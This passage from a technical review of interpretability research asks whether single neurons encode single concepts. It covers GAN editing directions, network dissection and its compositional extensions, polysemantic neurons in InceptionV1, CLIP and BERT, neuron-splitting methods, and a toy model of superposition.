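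Part of the conflict may already exist in layer4. Forcing 20 units on in the sky leaves the other 492 units there unchanged, so the later layers receive the door signal together with most of the activity that normally produces sky. Bau and colleagues mention that setting all the units at a position to their average values for an object tends to produce that object. This suggests that the other 492 units carry some of the missing context, and that the 20 best-matching units are only part of the pattern for a door.

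The fourth claim that "this network has a dog neuron" can include is that the network uses the neuron. The interventions support this claim, but only for sets of units. Bau and colleagues used this result to build a painting tool in which each brush, such as "dome" or "tree", switches 20 units on or off. As with VGG-16, they don't report whether well-chosen combinations of units would work better.

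### Editing along directions

Later work on image editing looked for such combinations. In *GANSpace* (2020), Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues studied StyleGAN, a GAN that turns its random numbers into a vector w of 512 numbers and feeds w to every layer of the generator. They drew a million of these vectors and applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the vectors vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to it, and so on. Moving w along one of these directions edits the image.

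The early directions were far more meaningful than random ones. In a cat generator, fixing the first eight coordinates and randomising the other 504 changed the cat's appearance but kept its pose. Fixing eight random directions did not separate pose from appearance.

But many of the directions mixed concepts. In a face generator, the first direction changed apparent gender fairly cleanly, while the second changed both gender and head rotation. This mixing occurred even though *GANSpace*'s directions are orthogonal by construction and positions along them are nearly independent. Positions along any two directions share at most 0.3 bits of information, although each carries about 7 to 9 bits.

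The analysis might not separate head rotation from gender if the two vary independently, equally strongly and with bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions. Turning the two directions together by any angle then gives another pair that is also orthogonal and independent, so the analysis cannot distinguish the original pair from the others. Härkönen and colleagues got a purer head rotation by applying the second direction only to the first three layers, so choosing where in the network to make the edit helped to separate the concepts.

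The effect of a direction depended on the rest of the image, as the effect of the door units did. The wrinkle direction added wrinkles to adults' faces but had no significant effect on a child's face. Making a car look sportier also put it on a more open road, plausibly because advertising photographs show sports cars on open roads. *Probing Perceptual Priors of MLLMs via Gibbs Sampling with Interpretable Generative Controls* (2026) used other controls because many *GANSpace* directions remain entangled.

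### One channel for one attribute

Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020), in *StyleSpace Analysis*, found much better evidence that single coordinates encode single concepts. Each layer of StyleGAN2, the next version of StyleGAN, converts w into a list of style values, whose entries are called style channels. Most channels scale the activation of one unit across the whole image (6,048 of 9,088 in the face generator). This gives the channels' axes a special role in the architecture, whereas each entry of w affects the style values of an entire layer.

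Wu and colleagues scored how well 31 face attributes line up with single coordinates. Disentanglement is high if each coordinate captures at most one attribute, and completeness is high if each attribute is captured by at most one coordinate. A perfect score on both would mean a single-neuron code for these attributes, with style channels in place of neurons.

| Coordinates | Disentanglement | Completeness |
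|---|---|---|
| The initial random numbers | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| The vector w | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Style channels | 0.75 | 0.87 |

The style channels might have an advantage because there are so many of them. Wu and colleagues also compared them with a version of w that has a separate copy for each layer, for a total of 9,216 numbers. On this second set of images, the style channels still scored higher, with 0.63 against 0.54 for disentanglement and 0.81 against 0.64 for completeness.

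They then looked for single channels that control an attribute. For each of 26 attributes, they found the channels whose values differed most between 1,000 faces with the attribute and faces in general, then changed each of the top 30 to see its effect. In 16 cases, including smiling, lipstick and grey hair, at least one channel controlled the attribute cleanly. They found none for the other ten, which included "young", "chubby" and "high cheekbones". A different search found single channels for two of the ten, arched eyebrows and bushy eyebrows. "Young" may need several channels because it combines attributes such as wrinkles and grey hair, which each had their own channel.

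Even in the successful cases, channels and attributes don't match one to one. Wu and colleagues list eight channels for a fringe and four for a receding hairline, with three channels on both lists. One channel controls both black and blond hair. Even if changing a channel changes an attribute, the generator may usually produce that attribute through other channels, just as the kitchen generator can draw windows without unit 314.

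Wu and colleagues compared the methods by changing an attribute by the same amount with each and measuring how much other attributes changed. Single style channels caused fewer side effects than *GANSpace* directions for gender, grey hair and lipstick. The *GANSpace* direction for lipstick also changed the lightness of the face. But all three attributes are among the 16 with a good single channel, so the comparison doesn't show how single channels perform on the other ten. Wu and colleagues also chose their channels using labelled examples, while *GANSpace* found its directions without labels. A fairer test would use the same examples to search for the best combination of style channels.

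Later editing methods tend to use more than one channel. *Attribute-Specific Manipulation Based on Layer-Wise Channels* (2023) again found that controlling a face attribute takes one channel in some cases and several in others. *Fantastic Style Channels and Where to Find Them* (2022) looks for groups of channels because many channels have overlapping effects. *Multi-Directional Subspace Editing in Style-Space* (2022) gives each attribute several directions, since a single direction allows only one way of changing the attribute.

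Most leading image generators are now diffusion models, which start from noise and remove it step by step. In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) compared neurons in one such model, SDXL Turbo, with directions from a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rewrite activations as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set. They took two prompts that differed in one respect, such as whether the animal was a pig or a bunny, and transferred activity from one image to the other while the model was generating it. The learned directions allowed finer control than the neurons did.

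Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, reached a similar conclusion for Stable Diffusion 1.5 by generating images that strongly activate a single channel or a single learned direction. One channel produced a mixture of eyes, noses, paws and fur, while one learned direction consistently produced human figures. The researchers judged the images by eye and presented only a few cases in detail. The mixed channel is polysemantic if dogs, cats and bears count as separate concepts, but it could also be a reasonable single unit for "animal", since the images that activated it most were all of animals.

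## Single units against combinations of units

Network dissection scores every unit against every concept but reports only the highest-scoring concept for each unit. Two later studies kept Broden's labels and the IoU score but used more than each unit's best match. *Net2Vec* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2018) combined units to recognise each concept. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) described each unit with a combination of concepts.

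### A weight for every unit

Fong and Vedaldi begin by arguing that at least some concepts must share units, because a layer usually has far fewer units than the number of concepts needed to interpret a complex scene. They mainly studied an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, using the 682 Broden concepts with pixel labels.

As in dissection, they mark the positions where a unit's activation is in its top 0.5%. Let b_k be 1 where unit k is marked and 0 elsewhere. For each concept they learn a weight r_k for every unit, and they assign a position to the concept if

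r_1 b_1 + r_2 b_2 + ... + r_m b_m > 0.

Training adjusts the weights to reduce errors on individual pixels. A single unit is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0.

They also trained classifiers to decide whether a concept appears anywhere in an image, using each unit's average activation over the image, without a threshold. In both tasks, they chose the units and weights on one set of images and measured performance on another, so a combination couldn't score higher just by fitting the training images more closely.

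Combinations did better on average in both tasks. In conv5, the learned weights matched or beat the best single unit for 75.7% of concepts in segmentation and 88.1% in classification. Most of the exceptions were concepts with few training images or very small objects, where the weights overfitted or training was unstable. The exceptions therefore don't show that a single unit encodes those concepts better.

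Some of the gain in segmentation may come from covering a larger area, as with the learned axes of Doumanoglou and colleagues, because a combination can join the regions of many units while a single unit keeps its fixed threshold. The classification results don't have this problem, but the single unit in that task was the one with the largest weight in the full classifier, which may not be the most accurate unit on its own.

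### How many units a concept needs

Fong and Vedaldi tested how many units a concept needs by keeping only the units with the largest weights and retraining. Segmentation in conv5 worked best with about 8 units for materials and parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. Classification came close to its best with about 15 units for scenes, and most other categories levelled off by 50. These figures are averages over whole categories, and a better-chosen set of units might be smaller.

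Sixteen units out of 256 suggests a fairly concentrated code for objects. In a random direction, the 16 largest of 256 entries would account for only about a third of the squared length. But adding units sometimes made segmentation worse because the larger set of weights was harder to train, so the early peak may partly reflect the training method.

Networks trained without labels seemed to spread concepts across more units. Combining units improved their segmentation scores five- to sixfold, compared with two- to fourfold in networks trained with labels. This fits the earlier finding that these networks have few object detectors, though the improvement can also be large simply because single units score poorly.

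Some units also served many concepts. In conv1, about 15% of units were the best single unit for at least 20 concepts in segmentation. Some sharing is unavoidable there because there are 682 concepts and only 64 units, or nearly 11 concepts per unit. More surprisingly, many units in the later layers were never the best for any concept. Concepts that share a unit can also be related. Unit 66 in conv5 picks out sheep, horses and cows, and it may respond to a single concept that Broden doesn't label, the torso of a farm animal.

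### Angles between the learned weights

The weights for a concept form a vector, so Fong and Vedaldi could measure the angles between concepts. In conv5, the segmentation vectors for "dog" and "cat" are about 36 degrees apart (a cosine of 0.81), and those for "wheel" and "bicycle" are about 31 degrees apart. In the classification task, the nearest concept to "dog" is "muzzle" rather than "cat", and "bedroom" and "headboard" are only 26 degrees apart. Concepts seem to be close in classification when they occur in the same image, and in segmentation when they look alike.

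These examples are nearest neighbours, so they are weak evidence about typical pairs. The vectors are learned to detect concepts, so the angles between them can differ from the angles between the concept directions. But two vectors that use separate sets of units have a cosine of 0, so the learned vectors for dogs and cats, whose cosine is not 0, must share units.

Adding and subtracting the vectors gave some sensible results. For example, "grass" minus "green" plus "blue" was closest to "sky". The similarity was only 0.17, and the closest of 682 random directions in 256 dimensions would typically reach about 0.19, so the result is evidence only because "sky" ranked first.

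### A formula for one unit

Mu and Andreas studied the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet18 trained on Places365. They described each unit with a formula built from 1,105 concepts. "A OR B" covers the pixels with either label, "A AND B" covers those with both, and "A AND NOT B" covers those with the first but not the second. There are far too many formulas to test them all, so they used beam search, which pursues only a few candidates at a time:

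1. Score every single concept by its IoU with the unit's marked region, and keep the ten best.
2. Extend each of the ten with every concept, using OR, AND or AND NOT. This gives about 33,000 candidates.
3. Score the candidates, keep the ten best, and repeat up to the maximum length.
4. Describe the unit with the highest-scoring formula.

The best single label for unit 106, for example, is "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A formula of three concepts raises the score to 0.12, and one of ten raises it to 0.17. The ten-concept formula includes bullrings, pitches, volleyball courts, batter's boxes, baseball stadiums, baseball fields, tennis courts and badminton courts, and excludes football fields and railings. The unit seems to respond to sports grounds in general, and "bullring" was only the best match among the available words.

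The arithmetic of IoU explains which concepts enter a formula. Let I be the number of pixels that the formula and the unit's region share, and U the number that at least one of them covers. If a new concept adds i pixels inside the unit's region and e pixels outside it, the score changes from I/U to (I + i)/(U + e), which is higher exactly when i/e is greater than I/U. At a score of 0.05, a concept improves the formula if more than 4.8% of its new pixels are inside the region. At 0.17, the requirement rises to 14.5%, which helps explain why extra concepts bring smaller and smaller gains.

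Exclusions follow the same rule in reverse. Excluding football fields improves a score of about 0.17 if less than about 14.5% of the removed pixels are inside the unit's region. The exclusion could therefore improve the score even if the unit were strongly active on 10% of those pixels, which is 20 times its average rate of 0.5%. "NOT football field" means that the unit responds less to football fields than to the rest of the list, but it may still respond to them.

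Across the layer, the mean IoU rose from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten, an increase of 68%. Mu and Andreas then inspected the formulas of 128 randomly chosen units by hand:

| What the formula describes | Units |
|---|---|
| Concepts related in meaning, such as kinds of tower | 50 |
| Concepts that look alike but are not obviously related in meaning | 28 |
| A narrower version of a concept, such as water that isn't blue | 10 |
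| At least some unrelated concepts | 40 |

They counted the first three groups, 69% of the units, as meaningful, and the remaining 31% as polysemantic. Classifying the 28 units in the second group depended most on human judgement. For example, one unit's formula was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", and they concluded from the images that it detects vertical rails, for which Broden has no label.

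A formula can also describe a unit perfectly without revealing how the layer stores its concepts. In the two-neuron code from earlier, suppose dog and grass are each either absent or present at strength 1. Before any ReLU, the first neuron's activation is 0.8 for a dog alone, 0.2 for a dog on grass, 0 for neither and -0.6 for grass alone. With a threshold of 0.5, its formula is "dog AND NOT grass". The second neuron's formula is "dog OR grass" at the same threshold, and "dog AND grass" at a threshold of 1. Each formula has a perfect IoU, but none of them shows that the layer stores two orthogonal concepts in directions that don't line up with its neurons.

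Thresholding can also discard information that a dot product with the activations would recover. With a threshold of 0.5, only the second neuron exceeds the threshold for both grass alone and a dog on grass, so no weighted sum of the thresholded values can tell the two apart.

### Do the formulas survive controls?

Allowing longer formulas can't lower the best score on the images used to find them, because the search can always keep the shorter formula. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) note in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* that the best possible IoU would approach 1 if formulas could be arbitrarily long. A rise in IoU is therefore weak evidence for a longer formula unless the formula also passes tests it could fail.

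Fong and Vedaldi used held-out images, but in their main text they report no comparison with random directions or untrained networks. Mu and Andreas report none of these three controls in their main text. Rare concepts are a particular risk for Mu and Andreas's method, because each step of the search tries thousands of candidates and a concept that appears in only a few images can overlap with a unit's region by chance.

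Mu and Andreas used some formulas to predict how the network would respond to edited images. One unit that helps the network recognise swimming holes responds to water that isn't blue. When they coloured the water blue, the prediction changed to "grotto", and several other networks made the same mistake. Another unit responds to both clean rooms and igloos, and pasting an igloo into a corridor changed the prediction to "clean room". These edits suggest that some formulas capture real behaviour, but Mu and Andreas selected the examples and don't give an overall success rate.

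They also note that 97% of the three-concept formulas belong to only one unit, compared with 42% of the single labels, and conclude that the units are more specialised than dissection suggests. But there are about 12 billion ways to write a three-concept formula using 1,105 concepts, so units that differed only by noise could easily get different formulas. Without a control, this is also weak evidence of specialisation.

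La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, ran the search on untrained networks. Instead of using only the strongest activations, they divided each unit's non-zero activations into five ranges and found a three-concept formula for each. The untrained networks produced formulas such as "black OR blue OR grey", which they call default labels. They then counted how often a trained ResNet18 produced the same kind of label:

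| Activation range | Units with a default label | Mean IoU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (weakest) | 93% | 0.27 |
| 2 | 37% | 0.15 |
| 3 | 1% | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0% | 0.10 |
| 5 (strongest) | 0% | 0.09 |

The formulas for strong activations therefore pass this control, while most of those for the weakest activations fail it. Yet the weakest range has the highest IoU. Large regions overlap by chance. For example, two unrelated regions that each cover 40% of the pixels have an expected IoU of 0.25, so scores from different activation ranges can't be compared directly.

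Formulas improve other measures less. With the usual top 0.5% of activations, going from one concept to three raised the mean IoU from 0.05 to 0.08, but the average share of a unit's marked region that the description covered rose only from 14% to 15%. Detection accuracy, the share of the described area where the unit is active, rose from 15% to 18%. La Rosa and colleagues attribute the higher IoU to formula length.

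A unit's formula is also less certain than it looks, because very different formulas can fit the unit almost equally well. In work revised in 2026, La Rosa and Gilpin developed an algorithm that finds the best formula of a given length without testing every candidate. Beam search had missed the best formula for 9% of units in ResNet18, 23% in AlexNet and 39% in DenseNet. Most of the corrected formulas used different concepts, but the scores barely changed. In ResNet18, for example, the mean IoU of the affected units rose from 0.073 to 0.077.

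Some formulas contained clauses that no image could test. One formula described a unit as responding to ball pits or flowers but not dining rooms. No image contained both a ball pit and a dining room, so the exclusion applied only to flowers. A better search can correct the formula's structure but doesn't reduce overfitting, because it optimises the score on the same images.

Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, tried to measure polysemanticity against a chance baseline. For each unit in two late stages of a ResNet-50, they took the 50 image patches that activated it most, grouped them by similarity, and scored how separate and recognisable the groups were. Units in the later stage scored as more polysemantic. But their baseline for separation randomly rotates the vectors that represent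 the patches, which leaves every distance between patches unchanged, so it can't show whether the groups are more separate than chance. The rankings were also unstable, with a correlation of only about 0.42 between results from 40 patches and from 50.

They also replaced the most activating patch for each of ten units. A patch from the same group increased the activation, and one from the unit's other group decreased it. This result is hard to reconcile with the unit responding strongly to both groups. A more direct control would rotate a trained layer at random, run the same formula search on the rotated units, and compare their scores with those of the original units on new images.

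### What one label leaves out

Network Dissection gives each unit a single label, which hides other concepts that the unit responds to. In the ResNet18 that Mu and Andreas studied, unit 21 is labelled "bookcase", but its three-concept formula is "bookcase OR fire station OR book". More of these hidden concepts appear when weaker activations are included. La Rosa and colleagues judged about 85% of units polysemantic across their full range of activity, although they warn that these judgements are subjective.

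The label also doesn't show that other units carry the same concept. Fifteen units in that ResNet18 have "pool table" as their best single label. The three-concept formulas for two of them add arcade machines and slot machines, while those for two others add golf courses and fairways. So none of these four units is strictly a pool-table unit, and none is the network's only source of information about pool tables.

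Freiesleben expects that removing all 37 units labelled "airplane" in a ResNet would only slightly impair its recognition of airplanes. The ski-resort experiment on VGG-16 doesn't test this prediction, because Bau and colleagues chose those 20 units by how much damage their removal did, not by their labels. To find every unit that carries a concept, a researcher has to search the concept's whole column of the table, including units labelled as something else.

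## A neuron for cat faces and car fronts

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. No ordinary word covers both cats and cars, so any single label would be wrong for some of the images the neuron responds to.

They used two methods to study neurons like this one. The first was to collect dataset examples, the real photographs that activate a neuron most. The second was feature visualisation, in which a program starts with an arbitrary image, calculates how each pixel affects the neuron's activation, changes every pixel slightly to raise it, and repeats this many times. Everything that appears in a visualisation is there because it raised the activation, whereas a photograph of a cat may also contain a sofa and a carpet, which can make it unclear what the neuron responds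 to.

The optimised images contain a whole cat's head with whiskers, as well as furry legs and the shiny metal of a car. If the neuron responded only to a simple shape that cats and cars share, such as the bright, round pair made by eyes or headlights, the images would need only that shape. Olah and colleagues concluded that the neuron responds to separate things rather than to a subtle common feature. A shared shape could still contribute to both responses, but it can't fully explain them.

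Neurons like this make a network's weights hard to read. If a neuron with five meanings feeds into another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections between concepts. A positive weight from the cat-and-car neuron to a later one could mean that cats are evidence for something, or that cars are, and we can't tell which from the weight.

### A clean car detector and the layer after it

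Such neurons can appear even after the network has separated the concepts, as Olah and colleagues show with an example from the same network. In the layer called mixed4c, one neuron detects cars by responding to windows in the upper part of its field of view and wheels in the lower part. The next layer has no equally clean car detector. Its weights spread the car signal over several neurons that mainly detect other things, especially dogs.

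Suppose four neurons each detect a different dog feature, and a car raises each by 0.5. One dog feature at full strength gives (1, 0, 0, 0) and a car gives (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), so a later layer can tell them apart. But a dog with all four features at half strength gives the same activations as a car. Olah and colleagues argue that this kind of sharing, an example of superposition, can work as long as cars and dogs don't appear together, and that it saves neurons for more important tasks.

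In this example, the car direction has a dot product of 0.5 with each dog direction, so it is 60 degrees from each of them, and no rotation could give all five concepts their own neurons. But a neuron that responds to both cats and cars doesn't prove that concept directions overlap in this way, since rotated orthogonal directions can also produce such a neuron. The car detector is better evidence of sharing because Olah and colleagues traced it through the weights, though it is only one example.

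### Spider-Man in photographs, drawings and words

A neuron can also respond to very different images that have something in common. OpenAI's CLIP consists of a vision network and a language network that learn together to match images from the internet with their captions. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) describes neurons near the end of the vision network. One responds to photographs of Spider-Man in costume, drawings of him, spiders, and images of the written word "spider". By contrast, a neuron in InceptionV1 that detects people responds to photographs of faces, but not significantly to drawings of faces or to text.

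They looked most closely at a neuron for Donald Trump, labelling about 650 images that activated it by different amounts. Over 90% of the images that pushed its activation more than 30 standard deviations above zero were related to Trump. The neuron responded more weakly to people who had worked with him, such as Mike Pence.

Goh and colleagues also classified 50 neurons from the last convolutional layer. They judged 38 interpretable, 9 polysemantic and 3 neither. Because the sample is small, the true share of interpretable neurons could be anywhere from 64% to 88%. *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (2025) reports much more mixing of concepts. It measures how a neuron affects CLIP's output through later parts of the network, and describes that effect with a small set of texts. Each neuron matched several concepts, often unrelated ones such as ships and cars. The two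 results are hard to compare because one is about the images that activate a neuron and the other is about the neuron's effect on the output. A description made of several texts is also more likely to look polysemantic than a single label.

CLIP's broad neurons seem to affect its decisions. OpenAI's summary of the work describes a finance neuron that responds to both piggy banks and the string "$$$". Activating this neuron with written dollar signs could make CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank. The text presumably changes other neurons too, so this is weaker evidence than changing the neuron's activation directly would provide. Goh and colleagues built a linear classifier that uses only about three neurons for each ImageNet class. The correct class was among its top five guesses for 56.4% of images, compared with 0.5% for random guessing.

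Most of the people CLIP can recognise have no neuron of their own. CLIP represents them with combinations of neurons, and the Trump neuron helps to represent Pence. CLIP can also often tell that a photograph was taken in San Francisco, but OpenAI's researchers couldn't find a San Francisco neuron, and the city didn't seem to break down neatly into neurons for concepts such as "California" and "city". They suspect that CLIP stores it as a direction or in some more complicated form.

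### One broad concept or several unrelated ones

*Zoom In* classifies a neuron that responds to dog heads facing either left or right as a dog-head detector, not as polysemantic, because the two cases are related. Whether a neuron is polysemantic therefore depends on which cases count as related.

Researchers cited the lack of a visual property common to cat faces and car fronts as evidence that the neuron is polysemantic. By that standard, the Spider-Man neuron would be polysemantic too, because a photograph of a man in a costume looks nothing like the word "spider". We count it as one concept because we know the images are connected in meaning.

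By contrast, Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, describe a neuron in the image classifier ResNet-50 that responds to toy windmills and dog ears, and they think it detects triangular shapes. Someone who had only the words "windmill" and "dog" would call the neuron polysemantic, while someone who thought of "triangle" would call it monosemantic.

| What the neuron responds to | Similar appearance? | Related meaning? |
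|---|---|---|
| Dog heads facing left or right | Yes | Yes |
| Spider-Man and the word "spider" | No | Yes |
| Toy windmills and dog ears | Yes | No |
| Cat faces and car fronts | No | No |

Only the first and last rows are clear under either standard. Some neurons in CLIP are even harder to classify. One responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, which have little in common except their first letters. Goh and colleagues call such neurons "conjoined", because the concepts overlap in one superficial respect and the neuron also responds to other things associated with each. They suggest that the overlap might be a coincidence, or might be left over from early in training, when the network couldn't yet tell the concepts apart.

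So the number of neurons counted as monosemantic depends partly on the observer's vocabulary. The count isn't arbitrary, since few people would think of a concept that covers cat faces and car fronts but not much else. But two researchers could agree about every image that activates a neuron and still disagree about whether it is monosemantic.

### How a mixed neuron can look clean

A neuron's top images can hide a second concept, just as dissection's single label can.

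Suppose a neuron responds to both cats and cars, with an average activation of 2 for cats and 1 for cars. Goh and colleagues report that the upper tail of a neuron's activations tends to be exponential, so assume that a cat exceeds activation t with probability e^(-t/2) and a car with probability e^(-t). In 10,000 photographs of each, about 3,680 cats and 1,350 cars would exceed t = 2, so cars would make up 27% of the photographs above that level. About 10 cats would exceed t = 13.8, while the expected number of cars is 0.01. The ten photographs with the highest activations would almost certainly all show cats, so the neuron would look like a cat detector.

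One of CLIP's Africa neurons also responds to more than one kind of image. Goh and colleagues labelled more than 400 images that activated it to different degrees. The strongest activations came mostly from flags, country names and other clear signs of a country. Medium activations, which are much more common, mostly reflected the ethnicity of people in the images. A researcher who saw only the top images would miss what the neuron usually responds to.

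More careful methods reduce this risk but don't remove it. Olah and colleagues combined seven kinds of evidence about InceptionV1's curve detectors, including tests with artificial curves and a version of the detectors with hand-set weights. They still couldn't rule out that something else activates these neurons in rare cases.

### One BERT neuron, several meanings

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) show in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that a neuron's apparent meaning can depend on which collection of examples a researcher uses. They represented each sentence by a list of 768 numbers from the final layer of BERT, a language model. Among questions from the website Quora, those that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. Among sentences from Wikipedia, the top ones described historical events and began with a date. In novels, the top sentences described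 characters taking small objects out of pockets and bags.

To find out how common this was, they drew 624,712 sentences from four collections. Annotators judged whether sets of ten sentences had a common pattern. Some sets contained the top sentences for a neuron, some contained the top sentences for a random direction in the 768-dimensional space, and others contained sentences chosen at random. Two annotators judged each set, without knowing whether it was random.

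| Sets of ten sentences | Number of sets | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% |

Random directions therefore looked meaningful about as often as neurons did. The patterns were also about equally strong, with an average of 6.8 matching sentences for neurons and 6.9 for random directions. But the patterns usually didn't hold from one collection to another, and neurons averaged 2.5 different patterns each.

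Bolukbasi and colleagues give three reasons. First, the four collections occupy different regions of BERT's activation space, so the sentences furthest along a direction in one collection may have little in common with those in another. Second, BERT places similar sentences close together, so the top sentences are often neighbours that share a topic. Similarly, the ten northernmost towns in France may share a dialect, and so may the ten northernmost in Japan, but "north" doesn't mean either dialect. Third, people sometimes see patterns that aren't there. One annotator found 27 patterns in 30 sets, and another found 30 in 52.

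They also looked for trends that held across whole collections. For each neuron and each of 915 words, they divided the sentences into five groups by the neuron's activation and checked whether the word became steadily more or less frequent from group to group. Five groups in random order would pass this test 1.7% of the time. In any one collection, 23% to 30% of the neuron-word pairs passed, but only about 1.6% showed the same trend in all four collections. That is still far more than chance would produce, so some of BERT's neurons have a consistent relationship with certain words.

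I don't think this experiment shows that BERT's neurons are no better than random directions. With so few sets, it could miss a real difference of up to about 20 percentage points. More seriously, the test is too easy to pass. The top images for random directions in image classifiers also looked coherent, but when Bau and colleagues scored AlexNet's neurons and rotated ones over a whole collection of images, the neurons scored clearly higher. There is also less reason to expect concepts to align with single neurons in BERT's final outputs than in AlexNet, because BERT doesn't apply a function like ReLU to each of those 768 numbers separately.

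### Splitting a neuron by its inputs

*Zoom In* suggests that researchers might "unfold" a network so that each polysemantic neuron becomes several pure ones. PURE attempts this for one neuron at a time. It assumes that different concepts activate the neuron through different neurons in the layer below. For neuron k and an image that activates it, the contribution of each lower neuron i is

R_i = A_i × (∂A_k/∂A_i),

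where A_i is the activation of the lower neuron and the second factor is how much neuron k's activation changes when A_i changes slightly.

Suppose a neuron's activation is 2 times a whisker neuron's activation plus 2 times a headlight neuron's. A cat that activates the whisker neuron at 3 and a car that activates the headlight neuron at 3 both give the neuron an activation of 6. The contributions from the whisker and headlight neurons are (6, 0) for the cat and (0, 6) for the car, so they distinguish the two cases even though the neuron's activation doesn't.

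Dreyer and colleagues applied this to the second-to-last layers of three ResNets. They took the 100 images that most activated each neuron, calculated the contributions for each image, and divided the images into two groups with similar contributions. They treated each group as a "virtual" neuron and assigned a new image to the one whose contributions were closest to its own. One neuron in ResNet-50 split into printed letters and orcas, and another split into badgers and hot dogs with ketchup and mustard.

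To evaluate the groups, they cropped each image to the part that activated the neuron and used CLIP to measure how similar the crops were. Grouping by contributions separated the crops better than grouping by the activations of the neuron's whole layer. This makes sense because the whole layer also responds to parts of the image that don't matter to the neuron. For example, one neuron detects vegetation on the horizon, but some of its top images also show airplanes or boats.

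The grouping method always produces as many groups as the researcher asks for, even if the neuron has only one meaning. Dreyer and colleagues therefore compared the average distance between crops in different groups with the average distance within groups. By this measure, they considered a few hundred of ResNet-50's 2,048 neurons more polysemantic than the rest. But the measure also separates toy windmills from dog ears, which they consider a single concept. It can also miss a second concept that produces weaker activations, as in the example with cats and cars, because it uses only the top 100 images.

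PURE also doesn't give each concept a neuron in the network itself. Later layers still receive one number from the original neuron, and determining whether a cat or a car produced it requires information from other neurons.

### Scoring polysemanticity

Gupta and Kumar reduce polysemanticity to one number, which they calculate from the groups they find among a unit's top image patches:

PSI = S × Q × D.

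S measures how well separated the groups are. Q measures how closely the groups match the images' class labels. D measures how much better each group matches its best text description than the next best. Each raw score is compared with a chance baseline and converted to a number between 0 and 1, where 0.5 is chance. PSI is the product of the three numbers, so a unit at chance on all of them has a PSI of 0.5³ = 0.125. One high-scoring unit in ResNet-50 divided its patches almost evenly between column-like structures and foliage, while a lower-scoring unit responded consistently to dog faces.

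According to their table, a randomly chosen unit from the later stage has a 98.7% chance of scoring higher than a random baseline, but their text gives 59.9% for what appears to be the same quantity. The separation score S alone reaches 100% with the rotation baseline described earlier, although it should do no better than chance there.

Even with a better baseline, a high PSI wouldn't necessarily mean that a unit responds to unrelated concepts. A unit that responds to two breeds of dog could score well on Q, because the breeds have different class labels. It could also score well on D if both groups clearly matched the word "dog", since D doesn't require the groups to match different descriptions. Gupta and Kumar also recalculated D for 200 units with a different text encoder, the network that turns descriptions into vectors. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.21,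 so the result depends heavily on which program acts as the "observer".

### Neurons for diagnoses

Knauer and Rodner searched for grandmother cells in TabPFN by ranking neurons instead of inspecting each neuron's top examples. The network has 12 layers of 192 neurons each, or 2,304 in total. The researchers used it to make four kinds of prediction about emergency patients, such as whether a patient would need intensive care within 12 hours.

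For each neuron and diagnosis, they measured the mutual information between the neuron's activation and the diagnosis, which is how much one reveals about the other. They then calculated

surprisal = -ln(share of neurons with at least as much information about the diagnosis),

selectivity = surprisal for this diagnosis / sum of surprisals for all diagnoses.

The neuron with the most information about a diagnosis has a surprisal of ln(2,304) = 7.74, even if it carries very little information. Selectivity also tends to be higher when there are fewer diagnoses to compare.

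For each prediction task, they picked the neuron and diagnosis with the best combination of surprisal and selectivity. The result was statistically significant in two of the four tasks. The highest selectivity, 0.73, was for a neuron in the last layer and the code for congenital malformations. Its surprisal was 6.13, or ln(2,304/5), so it ranked fifth for that diagnosis, behind four neurons that carried at least as much information about it. In another task, the neuron that ranked first for transport accidents had a selectivity of only 0.30.

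## More concepts than neurons in a toy network

A layer with m neurons can have at most m mutually orthogonal directions, so if it stores more than m concepts, some of their directions must overlap. Shi and colleagues show that for d concepts whose directions all have length 1, the squared dot products between different directions, summed over all ordered pairs, total at least d(d - m)/m. For three concepts and two neurons, this minimum is 1.5. With ten times as many concepts as neurons, each concept's squared overlaps with all the others add up to at least 9 on average.

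Elhage and colleagues built a toy model to find out when training leads to superposition. A network could instead avoid the interference that overlap causes by storing only m concepts and dropping the rest.

### Compressing a list of concepts

The input to the toy model is the list of concept strengths f = (f_1, ..., f_d) itself. Each strength is a random number between 0 and 1 with probability p, and 0 otherwise, so a small p means that concepts are rarely present. The network compresses this list into m numbers and then tries to reconstruct it:

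h = Wf, and f' = ReLU(WᵀWf + b).

The columns of W are the concept directions w_1, ..., w_d, so h is the usual sum of f_i w_i. Multiplying h by Wᵀ takes its dot product with every concept direction, which gives the usual readings, including interference. The list b adds a constant offset to each reading. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the average of

I_1 (f_1 - f'_1)² + ... + I_d (f_d - f'_d)²,

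where I_i is the importance of concept i. In a trained image classifier, nobody knows the full list of concepts. Here the researchers chose the concepts, and they can read each concept's direction directly from W.

When the network had two dimensions for five concepts of different importance, how it stored them depended on how rare they were. When all the concepts were always present, it stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each concept was absent 80% of the time, it stored the four most important as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as directions forming a pentagon. In larger versions, such as 20 concepts in five dimensions, the most important concepts were the last to lose their own dimensions as concepts became rarer.

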